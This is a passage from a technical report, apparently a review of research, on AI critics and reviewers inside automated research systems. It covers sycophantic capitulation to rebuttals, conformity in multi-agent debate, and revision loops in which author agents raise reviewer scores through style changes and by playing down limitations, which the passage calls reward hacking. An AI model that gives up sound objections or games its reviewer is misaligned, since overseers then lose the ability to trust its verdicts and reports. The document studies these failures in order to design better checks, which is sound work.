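Separate training can make a critic much stricter. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an open model to judge a robot's actions halved the number of failed actions it approved. But a critic may catch a smaller share of errors as the model it reviews improves. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. A critic therefore needs new tests, and perhaps new training, whenever the model it reviews changes.

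A stricter critic may still have the same blind spots. None of these studies measured whether separate training reduces the own-error excess. The verifier study by Lu and colleagues cannot show this either, because it averages results across both pairs that share a starting model and unrelated pairs.

Researchers could answer the question by running Jin and colleagues' test with hidden authorship on the same wrong results before and after training the critic. Suppose, for illustration, that before training the critic passes 80% of the author model's mistakes and 50% of other models' mistakes.

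| | Author's mistakes passed | Other models' mistakes passed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 50% | 4.0 |
| After training, stricter overall | 50% | 20% | 4.0 |
| After training, gap mostly closed | 25% | 20% | 1.3 |

In the second row, the critic has improved greatly, but its odds of approving one of the author's mistakes are still four times its odds of approving another model's. In the third row, training has removed most of that difference. As in any such test, the critic should also judge correct work. Training a critic from another developer's model on the same examples would show how much sharing a starting model still matters.

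General improvement may not be enough to close the gap. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about audio, found that some of the strongest critics were worse at judging their own reasoning than other models' reasoning. The gap may also be small for some tasks. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) found no evidence that five untrained frontier models were more optimistic about their own ideas than about others', but it did not measure missed errors.

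The source of the critic's training labels probably matters more than whether the critic and the research agent have separate weights. Experts or real experiments can identify errors that the starting model would have accepted, and the critic can learn from those corrections. Training on labels from the same model can make the critic more consistent, but it can't directly correct mistakes the model never notices. The most useful examples are therefore failures that the research agent missed but people or experiments found, with some kept out of training for the final test.

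## How critics respond when the author argues back

A critic that finds a real fault must still maintain its objection when the author disagrees. Many research systems let the author answer the review, and the critic then decides whether to keep its objections and whether to change the score. Most of the critics described so far gave a verdict and stopped. Even Fujimura's reviewer faced little disagreement, because the author adopted all of its findings at least in part.

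### Telling an update from a capitulation

A critic is often right to change its verdict after the author replies. Suppose it objects that a paper reports results from a single random seed. The author might reply with results from five seeds, or point to a page of the appendix where those results already appear. The critic can check either reply, and if it holds up, the critic is justified in withdrawing the objection. But if the author only insists that the critic has misunderstood and that the result is robust, a critic that withdraws the objection has capitulated.

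A simple count of changed verdicts combines changes that correct an error with changes that introduce one. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Fanous and colleagues in which models gave way in 58% of cases when challenged, but went from a right answer to a wrong one in only 15%.

A builder can test whether a critic is responding to new evidence or only to being argued with by giving it two versions of a rebuttal, in the same tone and at about the same length, with new evidence in only one. The test should use objections known to be sound until the evidence arrives, because a critic is right to drop a mistaken objection on a second reading. One way to get such objections is to remove a real experiment from a finished paper and wait for the critic to object that it is missing. One rebuttal then supplies the missing results, and the other only asserts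 that the paper's conclusion holds without them.

A third version, which asks the critic to look again without giving any argument, is also worth running, because some of the changes after a rebuttal come from being asked twice. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a bare "Are you sure?" made models change 4 to 11% of their answers, while a false counter-claim made them change 15 to 34%.

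The table shows three invented critics and the share of sound objections that each withdraws.

| Critic | Asked to look again | Rebuttal without evidence | Rebuttal with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 80% |
| B | 5% | 70% | 80% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 5% |

With critic B, evidence adds only 10 points to what confident wording achieves alone. A builder who tested only rebuttals with evidence would miss this and think A and B equally good. Critic C never gives in, but a rebuttal round with it is pointless because it ignores good answers too.

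### Confident replies with no evidence

Wang and colleagues tested whether AI referees change their scores after a confident rebuttal that contains no new evidence. They used 100 submissions to the 2025 ICLR conference, 25 each from those rejected, accepted as posters, accepted as spotlights and accepted as full talks. The referees, Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1, scored papers from 0 to 10. A program then wrote a rebuttal of this kind to each referee's criticisms, and the referee scored the paper again.

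The average score rose by 0.53 points. Gemini's rose by 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.48) and GPT's by 0.65 (0.58 to 0.71). Wang and colleagues report that 81% of papers gained and none lost, although their chart's caption gives 89% for the share that gained. Rejected papers gained about as much as the best ones.

If every paper's score rises by the same amount, their ranking stays the same. But research systems often compare a score with a fixed threshold. ARIS, for example, stops revising a draft once its score passes 6 out of 10, so a half-point rise would let a draft rated 5.6 pass unchanged.

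The experiment did not include matching rebuttals with evidence, so it cannot show whether evidence would have changed these referees' scores more. The reported results also don't separate the effect of the rebuttal from the effect of asking for a second score. Random variation between the two scores can't explain the result, because it would have lowered some of them. Some of the original criticisms were probably mistaken, and dropping those does no harm, but a rebuttal without evidence gave the referee no way to identify them.

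The style of pushback also affects whether a model yields. *SPINE* (2026), a multi-turn test of models under pressure, recorded how often a model yielded after each kind of message.

| Kind of pushback | Turns | Model gave ground |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to emotion | 2,799 | 44.3% |
| Appeal to credibility | 4,516 | 25.6% |
| Faulty logic | 6,237 | 20.0% |
| No fallacy | 2,219 | 21.6% |

Faulty logic persuaded the models no more often than pushback without a fallacy, while emotional appeals persuaded them about twice as often. An author agent is unlikely to appeal to its reviewer's emotions, but it may well claim expertise or insist that a point is common knowledge.

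Four of the models in *SPINE* had readable reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer. In most cases where one of them finally gave in, its trace still contained the correct position. A builder with access to the critic's traces can check for objections that the critic repeats in its reasoning but withdraws in its reply.

### How often human reviewers change their scores

Human reviewers change their scores much less often. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compared scores before and after the rebuttal period for more than 70,000 reviews from two years of the conference.

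| | Score raised | Unchanged | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, ICLR 2024 | 17% | 81% | 1% |
| Human reviewers, ICLR 2025 | 23% | 75% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1, no evidence | 81% | 19% | 0% |

The human figures include many reviews that the authors never answered. Kargaran and colleagues also give the share of reviews with an author reply, which implies a rate of increases among answered reviews of about 22% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. Both rates are still far below 81%, even though human authors could offer new experiments and the simulated ones could not.

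When people raised a score, they raised it by 1.7 points on average, compared with roughly 0.65 for the models. Part of that difference comes from the scale, because ICLR reviewers could give only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so the smallest change was a full point. A human reviewer who was slightly reassured may have left the score alone, while a model could raise it by a fraction of a point. The gap between 81% and 30% therefore overstates how much more easily an author's reply changes the models' assessments, but the scale is unlikely to explain all of it.

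Scores changed to a similar extent at a second conference. Lu (2026), in *From peer review nuances to best practices*, examined 3,006 reviews from EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference, and found that the overall score changed after the rebuttal in 29.7% of them. Most of these changes were half a point, and about two thirds of the half-point changes fell at a boundary between recommendations. Lu does not report how many scores went up.

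Kargaran and colleagues had a language model label the strategies in the rebuttals, then fitted a statistical model to see which ones were associated with score changes. Replies that backed a clarification with evidence were associated with score increases, while vague or generic defences and evasive answers were associated with unchanged scores. This is roughly what a builder would want from a critic, but bare statements of agreement or disagreement were also associated with increases, and the estimates for all of these strategies varied a good deal between runs of the analysis.

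Initial scores also mattered more than the kind of reply. Reviewers who had scored a paper low were more likely to raise their scores, especially if the other reviewers had scored it higher. These are correlations, and authors with strong papers may have had more evidence to offer. Human review is a useful comparison, but human reviewers don't respond to evidence alone either.

### Why a model judges better with both answers in front of it

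Models can be good at judging between two competing answers and still abandon a correct answer when a user disputes it. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) investigated why by presenting the same disagreement to the same model in different forms.

Eight models answered multiple-choice questions from five sets, covering subjects from medicine to logic, and wrote out their reasoning. Each model was then tested on questions where another model, the challenger, had given a different answer. The first model was right in about half of these pairs, and the challenger was right in the other half. In the conversational version, the first model received the challenger's answer as a user's reply. In the judging version, the first model saw the question and both answers in a new prompt and chose the more accurate answer.

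The table gives averages over the eight models. The first column of figures measures capitulation and the second measures useful correction.

| How the challenge arrived | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers at once, for judging | 31.1% | 55.7% | 25 points |
| A reply with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21 points |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is …" | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22 points |
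| A neutral reply with the answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15 points |
| "The answer should be …" | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17 points |

A model that ignored who was right would have a difference of zero. Judging both answers at once gave the largest difference. GPT-4.1 abandoned 23.5% of its right answers in conversation but only 13.4% as a judge. GPT-4o mini was an exception, changing its answer more often as a judge than in conversation.

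Both replies in the last two rows of the table give a letter and no argument, so the models had no more reason to accept one than the other. Yet they abandoned right answers more than four times as often after the assertive one. Tone may not be the only cause, because the neutral reply also asked the model to take its earlier analysis into account.

Kim and Khashabi do not establish why conversation has this effect. A likely explanation is that training rewards models for agreeing with users, a tendency they trace through earlier research. In conversation, a model has to contradict the user to keep its position, which it doesn't have to do when it judges two answers side by side. The model can concede without doubting its own work, since the models Khullar and colleagues tested overrated their own work when nobody objected.

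The quality of the argument did make some difference. In a sample of 319 full rebuttals, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the reasoning on each side out of 25. Where the challenged model had changed its answer, the rebuttal's reasoning scored 0.9 points higher on average than the original reasoning. Where it had not, the original scored 2.6 points higher. But longer reasoning also made wrong challenges more persuasive, so a critic will withdraw more of its objections, both sound and mistaken, when the author argues at length.

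Whether listening helps at all depends on how often the critic was right to begin with. If c is the share of right positions that it abandons and w the share of wrong ones that it corrects, hearing the challenge improves its accuracy only when the share of its positions that were right is below

w / (w + c)

A critic does better to ignore all of these challenges if the share of disputes in which it is right is above 55.7 / (55.7 + 31.1), or 64%, for the side-by-side judgement, and above 55% for the assertive reply. Assuming the two rates stay the same, a critic that is right in 80% of its disputes would fall to 66% accuracy with the side-by-side judgement and 38% with the assertive reply. The exact figures will not carry over to a current research system, because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and the questions had no files to inspect, but they do show that a critic needs evidence even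 when the format is better.

Kim and Khashabi also read the models' replies and found that the models distorted or dropped their original reasoning to fit the new answer, and seldom apologised. A critic's written explanation for raising a score is therefore weak evidence that the higher score is justified.

In some settings, models are better at telling correct claims from incorrect ones. In *MT-PingEval* (2026), pairs of agents played games in which each had information the other lacked. Gemini 2.5 models accepted their partner's correct proposals far more often than incorrect ones, and 90 to 95% of the proposals they accepted were correct. A plausible reason is that each player could compare the proposal with its own information. A critic that can open the logs can similarly compare the author's rebuttal with them, but a critic that has only the rebuttal has to judge it by how convincing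 it sounds.

### When author and critic share a model

None of the experiments above had a research agent defend its work to a critic running on the same base model. The closest test is *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025), which simulated a conference with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in every role. Reviewer agents with different priorities assessed 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions. For each submission, an author agent read the paper and its reviews and wrote one rebuttal. The reviewers could then respond once and revise their recommendations. People had written the papers, so the author agent was defending work it had not done.

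Sahu and colleagues compared the recommendations with the conference's real decisions. The table gives the F1 scores, averaged over accepted and rejected papers, for the three reviewers they studied in most detail.

| Reviewer's priority | Before the rebuttal | After the rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| Clarity | 68.2 | 63.0 |
| Experiments | 70.7 | 60.4 |

All three reviewers agreed less with the conference's decisions after reading the rebuttal, because they recommended more papers that the conference had rejected. They also turned down fewer papers that it had accepted, but this improvement was too small to make up the difference. The same thing happened when the reviewers worked without a summary of related literature.

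Sahu and colleagues suggest that the reviewers deferred to the rebuttals because the rebuttals appeared to come from human authors. The rebuttals' content may also have contributed. The author agent could clarify a point, cite literature or promise a revision such as an extra experiment, but it did not run the experiment, so a reviewer that raised its score for such a promise was crediting work that had not been done.

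Sharing a model may have made the reviewers more compliant, but we can't tell without a comparison in which another model wrote the rebuttals. A model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible, and it may do the same with its own arguments for them. On the other hand, a critic that has the same knowledge as the author and still objects may already have accounted for the author's best reply. No published experiment seems to give one critic matched rebuttals from its own model and from another, with and without evidence. Such an experiment would answer the question, and a builder who already has two models could run it on a few hundred known faults.

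### Several critics at once

When there are several critics, each may shift toward the other critics' views as well as the author's. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, measured this in debates between agents that ran on Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B or one of each. The agents answered multiple-choice questions, read each other's answers and answered again for five rounds.

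Yao and colleagues looked at debates in which the agents disagreed at the start and at least one of them was right. They counted a debate as a collapse if it did not end with all the agents agreeing on the right answer or a judge choosing it. The table shows how often debates between pairs of agents collapsed on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions on academic subjects, and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

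| Pair | MMLU-Pro, no judge | MMLU-Pro, judge | CommonsenseQA, no judge | CommonsenseQA, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen agents | 62.7% | 45.8% | 81.7% | 41.3% |
| Two Llama agents | 62.1% | 36.8% | 86.4% | 41.2% |
| One of each | 55.3% | 41.6% | 80.4% | 35.5% |

The figures without a judge include debates that ended in continued disagreement, so they overstate how often the wrong side won. A judge has to pick a side, which by itself lowers the failure rate. Judges failed in 36 to 46% of cases, only somewhat better than the 50% expected from choosing at random between a right and a wrong answer. The judge was also Qwen, so every participant in the first row ran on the same model.

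Mixing models slightly reduced collapse when there was no judge, but the mixed pairs had lower overall accuracy than two Qwen agents. With three agents, collapse without a judge fell to between 27 and 52%, and adding a judge no longer consistently helped.

Across the CommonsenseQA debates, agents that abandoned right answers more often also got higher scores for echoing others, with a correlation of 0.90. Some of that correlation follows from the definition, because GPT-5-mini assigned the scores and its instructions counted changing an answer to match others without independent reasoning as a sign of echoing. The "echo" verdicts in TeamBench, where a verifier repeated the executor's claim of success, look like the same behavior.

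Telling the agents to be more stubborn did not help much. Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts that ranged from a "troublemaker" that defends its own reasoning to a "peacemaker" that seeks agreement. Accuracy for two Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA stayed between 82.0% and 83.9% across all combinations of these prompts, and was lowest with two peacemakers. Changing the judge's prompt in the same way made almost no difference.

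Model size matters more. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) placed a model among seven peers and varied how many peers opposed the wrong answer the others gave. The table shows how often the model went along with the wrong answer.

| Peers opposing the wrong answer | Small models (up to 4 billion parameters) | Medium (7–14 billion) | Large (27 billion or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
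| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

In the classic experiments on people, having one ally was enough for most of them to resist the majority. Large models also conformed less with each additional ally, but small and medium models mostly resisted only when the allies approached a majority. Adding a single dissenting critic to a panel of small models would therefore do little to keep the others from conforming.

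An agent that joins the majority may not have changed its view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activations of four models on questions that require an intermediate fact. When the experimenters hid an agent's earlier answer from it, the agents that gave in to the majority still represented the fact their earlier answer was based on. Hiding the answer also changed how often agents gave in. For Qwen3.5-4B, the rate rose from 8% to 89%. A critic may therefore be much easier to talk out of its earlier verdict when it can't see that verdict.

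All this makes it doubtful that critics should debate at all. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that debate lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA for every group of models it tested. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites Choi and colleagues, who found no significant difference between debating and answering independently when both used the same method to combine answers. If this holds, a builder can collect separate verdicts and skip the discussion.

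Human reviewers conform as well. Kargaran and colleagues found that the average disagreement between reviewers of an ICLR paper shrank by 9 to 10% over the rebuttal period. Many reviewers changed their scores, mostly upward, within an hour of the reviews' release, when few authors could have replied. Those reviewers had probably just read each other's reviews.

### Rules for a rebuttal round

No study has tested a full set of rules for rebuttals between agents, but the experiments support several of them separately.

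The first rule is that the critic can raise a score only when it names the evidence that answers a specific objection, such as a log, a new result file or a passage it had overlooked. A script can check that the file exists and contains the quoted number. Wang and colleagues' result is the main reason for this rule, because their referees would have had no such evidence to name. If the author promises to run an experiment, the objection should stay open until the results arrive. Kong and colleagues likewise say that a rebuttal needs to be grounded in evidence and that actual revisions should follow it. A drawback of the rule is that some objections concern judgement, such as whether a contribution is important, and no file can settle those. In such cases, a builder can show the author's reply beside the objection without changing the score.

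The critic that raised the objection should not decide alone whether the author has answered it. A fresh session can receive the objection, the rebuttal and the evidence together, without the earlier conversation. Kim and Khashabi recommend this for anyone trying to correct a model, and their judges ran on the same model that had given the first answer, so this does not require a second model. The order of the two sides should vary, because Gottweis and colleagues found that Gemini preferred the second hypothesis. It also makes sense to put both sides into the same plain format first, because a confident tone was so persuasive in conversation. Kim and Khashabi's judges still abandoned 31% of right answers, so the requirement for evidence should apply to judges too.

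The judge also has to check both sides' claims. In *ReviewerToo*'s simulated conference, a final reviewer compared the other reviewers' claims with the submitted paper and discarded unsupported ones, so that unduly negative reviewers would not sway the decision. Sahu and colleagues describe no equivalent check on the author's claims, apart from a requirement that the rebuttal cite something. A system that checked only the reviewers' claims would let bad answers from the author through.

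Objections should stay in a log, with their original wording and score, until a judge closes them. The author should be able to add evidence to the log but not delete or close an entry. *Silent Dissent* gives some support for keeping earlier verdicts visible, although it tested answers to questions rather than reviews, and a visible record could also make a critic less willing to drop a mistaken objection. Even if the log has no effect on the critic, it is needed to measure capitulation afterwards. The website that hosts ICLR's reviews overwrites old scores, so Kargaran and colleagues had to save their own copies before the rebuttals began. Lu shows that using post-rebuttal scores instead of the originals can change which model ranks first. When models predicted scores from the text of the original reviews, Qwen3.5-27B was the most accurate against the original scores, but a smaller model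 was the most accurate against the post-rebuttal scores.

Each critic on a panel should record its verdict before it sees the others', and the system should keep that verdict even if the critic later changes it. Estimates of how many independent votes the panel is equivalent to should also use these first verdicts, because discussion makes the critics agree more without making them more reliable.

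Finally, the system should limit the number of replies. Suppose a critic has a 20% chance of yielding each time the author objects, close to the rate in *SPINE* for pushback without a fallacy. If the chances were independent, the critic would yield at least once in five replies 67% of the time. An author that can keep arguing until the critic yields will usually win, so after one or two exchanges an unresolved objection should go to a person or stay attached to the paper.

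## Revising repeatedly against the reviewer's score

In a revision loop, a reviewer scores a draft, the author revises it in response to the comments, and the reviewer scores the new version. The loop ends when the score reaches a threshold, as in ARIS, or after a set number of rounds. Unlike the training that used CycleReviewer's scores as a reward, the loop doesn't change any weights, but it still moves the text towards whatever the reviewer scores highly. A critic that never gives in during an argument doesn't prevent this, because the author changes the paper instead of disputing the objection.

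### Why the highest-scored draft is overrated

Suppose, with invented figures, that an author writes several drafts whose true quality averages 5 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The reviewer's score for each draft is its true quality plus an error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.8. The system keeps the draft with the highest score.

| Drafts scored | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overrated by |
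|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.16 | 5.42 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 6.87 | 5.67 | 1.20 |

This reviewer overrates the highest-scoring of five drafts by 0.74 points, even though it is not lenient on average. A draft can come first because it is good or because the reviewer overrates it. The reviewer's errors account for 64% of the variance in the scores, 0.8² / (0.6² + 0.8²), so they also account for 64% of the winner's lead. Writing more drafts produces a better paper, but the score rises almost three times as fast as the quality.

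Scoring the winner again with a second reviewer helps only if that reviewer makes different errors from the first. If the two reviewers' errors are the same size and have a correlation of r, the second reviewer overrates the winner by r × 0.74 points. That is 0.67 points at r = 0.9, a plausible correlation for another session of the same model, and 0.30 points at r = 0.4.

Stopping at a threshold score has a similar effect. Suppose a paper's true quality stays at 5 through every revision, and the loop stops at a score of 6. Each review has an 11% chance of passing the paper, so if the errors are independent, it passes at least one of five reviews 43% of the time. If the errors are consistent, repeated reviews raise its chance of passing by less, but the author can learn from the comments what the reviewer overrates and write more of it.

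### One model as author and judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested a revision loop in which the same model was both writer and judge. GPT-3.5 rewrote 23 college application essays five times each, following scores and feedback from another GPT-3.5 session. Three people rated each version by the same written criteria. The judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell at the last rewrite. GPT-4 also overrated its own essays, but by less, and people found its later versions better.

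The judge's scores depended heavily on what it could see. A GPT-3.5 judge that read only the current essay gave scores close to the human ones. Inside the loop, the judge clearly overrated the essays when it and the author saw the same number of earlier rounds, but the gap between its scores and the human ones was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues did not test a judge that ran on a different model from the author, and both of their models are now old. Still, their result is a reason to start each round's review in a fresh context.

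### Rejected papers that came back

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, ran a similar loop on research papers. DeepSeek-V3 wrote papers from ideas by DeepSeek-R1, and R1 also played every role in the review. V3 predicted the results in its papers instead of running experiments. The reviewers scored 100 of these papers and 100 human-written ICLR submissions on the same topics, and accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6. In the first round, they accepted 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones.

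DeepSeek-V3 then revised the rejected papers to answer their reviews. The average score of the 22 model-written papers rose from 5.79 to 6.09, and that of 35 human-written papers rose from 5.66 to 6.02. The reviewers had accepted every model-written paper by the third round, but at the sixth they still had not accepted 5% of the human-written papers.

Some of the rise after the first revision would probably have happened without any changes, because papers chosen for their low scores include some that the reviewer happened to underrate, and these would tend to score higher on a second review. Scores from other models fit this explanation. The average for the same 22 model-written papers rose by 0.30 points with the DeepSeek reviewer that had rejected them, but by only 0.19 with Qwen3, 0.10 with ChatGPT-4o and not at all with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The author's revisions may also have suited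 DeepSeek's scoring in particular.

Human judges did not share the reviewers' preference for model-written papers. Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs in which the reviewer's score most favoured the model-written paper and asked two people per pair to choose the better paper without knowing who had written it. The judges chose the human-written paper in 57% of judgements and the model-written one in 33%, even though the experimenters had removed the figures and appendices from the human-written papers. Six of the 13 judges had never reviewed a paper. Choosing these pairs also selected the reviewer's largest errors, so the result shows how wrong the reviewer could be but cannot be used to estimate how often it was wrong.

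Two of the researchers compared passages from the model-written papers before and after revision, and found improvements on 81 of the 174 objections that rewriting could address, or 47%. (The counts in the appendix imply 194 such objections, which would make it 42%.) The system could not address another 56 objections because they required practical work, such as comparisons with new models. Nobody compared the revised papers as a whole with the originals.

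The human-written papers that never passed had received about 5 out of 10 from ICLR's real reviewers, and ICLR had accepted one of them in 2024. Low-scoring human papers were more likely to discuss risks, bias or limitations, and their scores tended to be lower when the abstract contained more negative words. A research agent that revises its paper to raise such a reviewer's score has an incentive to play down the paper's limitations.

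### Higher scores without better science

To measure how far rewriting alone can raise a score, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had models rewrite 60 ICLR 2026 submissions without running new experiments. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewer model, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly all of them. They chose the papers at random, not for their low scores, so reviewing them again without changes should not have raised the average. Most of the changes were stylistic, and the more substantive ones were mostly interpretations that the experiments did not support.

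The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. Baumann and colleagues see this as consistent with self-preference, because GPT models did all the rewriting. But the experiment included no papers rewritten by Claude, so it can't rule out that GPT reviewers raise their scores more whichever model does the rewriting.

Replacing the general score with measures of specific flaws does not solve the problem. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines six measures of broken reasoning in a paper, such as the share of key claims in the introduction that nothing earlier leads up to. A model told to revise against these measures improved the numbers without fixing the reasoning. The researchers got better results by keeping an edit only if the original manuscript, the code and the result files supported it. The remaining gap between model-written and human-written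 papers was then 63% smaller than with the best alternative. That gap is based on the same six measures that guided the edits, so the result also needs an outside check.

### Scoring the revisions with a separate reviewer

A builder can test a revision loop by having a second reviewer score the same drafts without showing its comments to the author. Two recent systems did this, and both also let the author run new experiments between reviews. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to improve on the methods of published machine-learning papers. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one that revises existing papers, most of which ICLR had rejected.

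| Loop | Rise in the guiding reviewer's score | Rise in separate reviewers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, one revision of model-written papers | 0.30 | 0 to 0.19 |
| Vats and colleagues, best of five revisions | 1.16 | 0.65 |
| Nam and colleagues, two rounds | 2.4 | 0.1 |

In ScientistTwo, an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer reviews and scores each draft. If the score is below 8, a rebuttal agent plans and runs extra experiments to answer the reviewer's objections, and another agent adds the results to the paper. ScholarPeer then scores the new version, so the same reviewer guides the revision and grades the result. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had no part in the revisions, scored the same drafts of 49 papers.

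| Rounds of revision | ScholarPeer's average | ScholarPeer would accept | Stanford reviewer's average | Stanford reviewer would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 47% | 5.6 | 49% |
| 1 | 6.9 | 80% | 5.8 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 94% | 5.7 | 69% |

The first round of revision probably improved the papers. The number that the Stanford reviewer would have accepted rose from 24 to 36, although its average score rose by only 0.2 points, so many drafts must have been close to its threshold. The second round raised ScholarPeer's average score by another 0.7 points, but the Stanford reviewer would have accepted two fewer papers. That gain may reflect only a better fit to ScholarPeer.

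This comparison can't show how much the extra experiments contributed, because the first round introduced them together with the rewriting. Nine human reviewers rated 33 finished papers about as highly overall as accepted human-written papers, but they did not rate the earlier drafts.

Vats and colleagues put 30 papers through five rounds of revision. The first round followed the conference's real reviews, and later rounds followed an AI reviewer with no memory of earlier drafts or scores. The gains in the table are probably too high for both reviewers, because each reviewer's figure uses the version of each paper that the reviewer scored highest. If a reviewer's scores had a random error of 0.5 points, the highest-scoring of five versions identical to the original would seem 0.58 points better. But average scores also rose over the rounds, so choosing the highest-scoring version does not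 explain the whole gain.

The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines, but only 2 of 18 objections about novelty or significance. In 14 of the unresolved objections, the reviewer cited earlier work, and the researchers found that all 23 cited papers existed and supported the criticism. More rounds would not have helped with these objections, because the system had instructions to keep the paper's central idea.

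Vats and colleagues also report that papers improved more when the author used the reviewer's comments than when it followed a fixed self-review prompt. However, only that same reviewer scored the self-revised papers, so the comparison favours the papers that the author had revised to suit that reviewer.

A separate AI reviewer is also a weaker check than a person. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Rewriting alone raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points, so much of the 0.65-point rise from the Stanford reviewer could have come from better presentation.

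Two reviewers can score the same papers differently because they saw different material, even if the author has not learned to please either one. The reviewer inside Fujimura's system rated the papers' verifiability at 5.0 out of 5, while two outside models gave 4.3 and 2.8. The inside reviewer had read the first drafts and could open the research records, but the outside models saw only the final papers. A fair comparison would give every reviewer the same drafts and files.

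### Mistakes that survive every round

Pass/fail verdicts can also lock in mistakes. Jin and colleagues ran their medical-image models in a five-turn loop, in which a fresh session judged each answer and passed its verdict and explanation to the answering model for the next attempt. Depending on the question set, 66.9 to 96.0% of initially wrong answers were still wrong when the loop accepted them, and only 1.5 to 5.9% were corrected. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% because the loop spoiled more right answers than it corrected wrong ones.

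With MirageCheck as the reviewer, accuracy ended at 41.3%, almost exactly where it began. The reviewer accepted a wrong answer at least once in 43% of the initially wrong cases, down from 88%. The better check kept revision from lowering accuracy, but the author agent still could not find many more right answers.

Saved reviews can mislead a system even when they are correct. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, built a system that tried to solve an open problem about error-correcting codes. It saved lemmas from both its proofs and their reviews, as small proved statements that later attempts could build on. Of the 93 saved lemmas, 24 came from reviews of rejected proofs. In one review, the reviewer had pointed out that a proof's own equations gave 4/9, not 5/8. The system stored this correction as a lemma without recording that the equations belonged to a rejected proof, so a later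 author could mistake it for an established fact about the problem.

About 12% of the library's answers to author agents cited at least one lemma from a review. Xu and colleagues did not test whether these lemmas made later proofs worse. A builder can reduce this risk by storing each criticism with the claim it addresses and the verdict on that claim.

The same system could also rarely have met its stopping rule, which required GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all to approve a proof. The system counted errors and unreadable output as rejections, and Claude returned one or the other in 10 of the 12 reviews, so in those reviews the proof could not pass whatever the other two models decided. To the operators, this looked the same as a unanimous rejection. A system should therefore log failed reviews separately from rejections and run them again.

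Requiring more than one approval prevented some false announcements. Gemini approved three proofs, presented as solutions to the problem, that GPT rejected. Gemini wrote at least one of the three itself, because only two of the 12 proofs came from another model. No expert checked the three proofs.

### When to stop revising

Rescoring an unchanged draft shows how much a score moves by chance. If the second score is often half a point higher or lower, a half-point rise after one revision is weak evidence that the revision improved the draft. The system should also keep every version, because the last draft may not be the best.

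The separate reviewer should score the drafts without sending comments to the author. If its score stops rising while the guiding reviewer's keeps rising, as happened after ScientistTwo's first round, further revision is probably fitting the paper to the guiding reviewer. If the separate reviewer also chooses the final draft, its score for that draft will be too high, for the same reason as in the invented example. The builder then needs a third reviewer, preferably a person, to provide the reported score.

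It also makes sense to sort the objections before each round. The author can answer a request for a missing baseline by running that baseline. An objection to the central idea should go back to the idea stage or to a person, because rewriting the paper may raise its score without answering the objection.

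## Testing a reviewer with planted errors

A builder can test a reviewer before relying on it, usually by inserting errors into sound papers and counting how many the reviewer finds. The test should also include unaltered copies, because a reviewer that objects to everything will find most of the errors too.

### Setting up the test

The test papers should be newer than the reviewer's training data, so that it can't recall the original text. The person building the test plants errors of several kinds and levels of severity, making one small edit for each, and records where they are. The reviewer works under its normal instructions and isn't told that the papers have been altered. It gets credit only for naming the altered claim, not for a vague complaint about the right section.

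If the reviewer can open the logs and code, a good test includes errors planted only in the paper and errors planted in the code. When the test builder changes a number only in the paper, the reviewer can find the error by comparing the paper with the logs. But if the builder changes the code, reruns the experiment and reports the new result, the paper, code and logs all agree, so the reviewer has to notice that the method is wrong.

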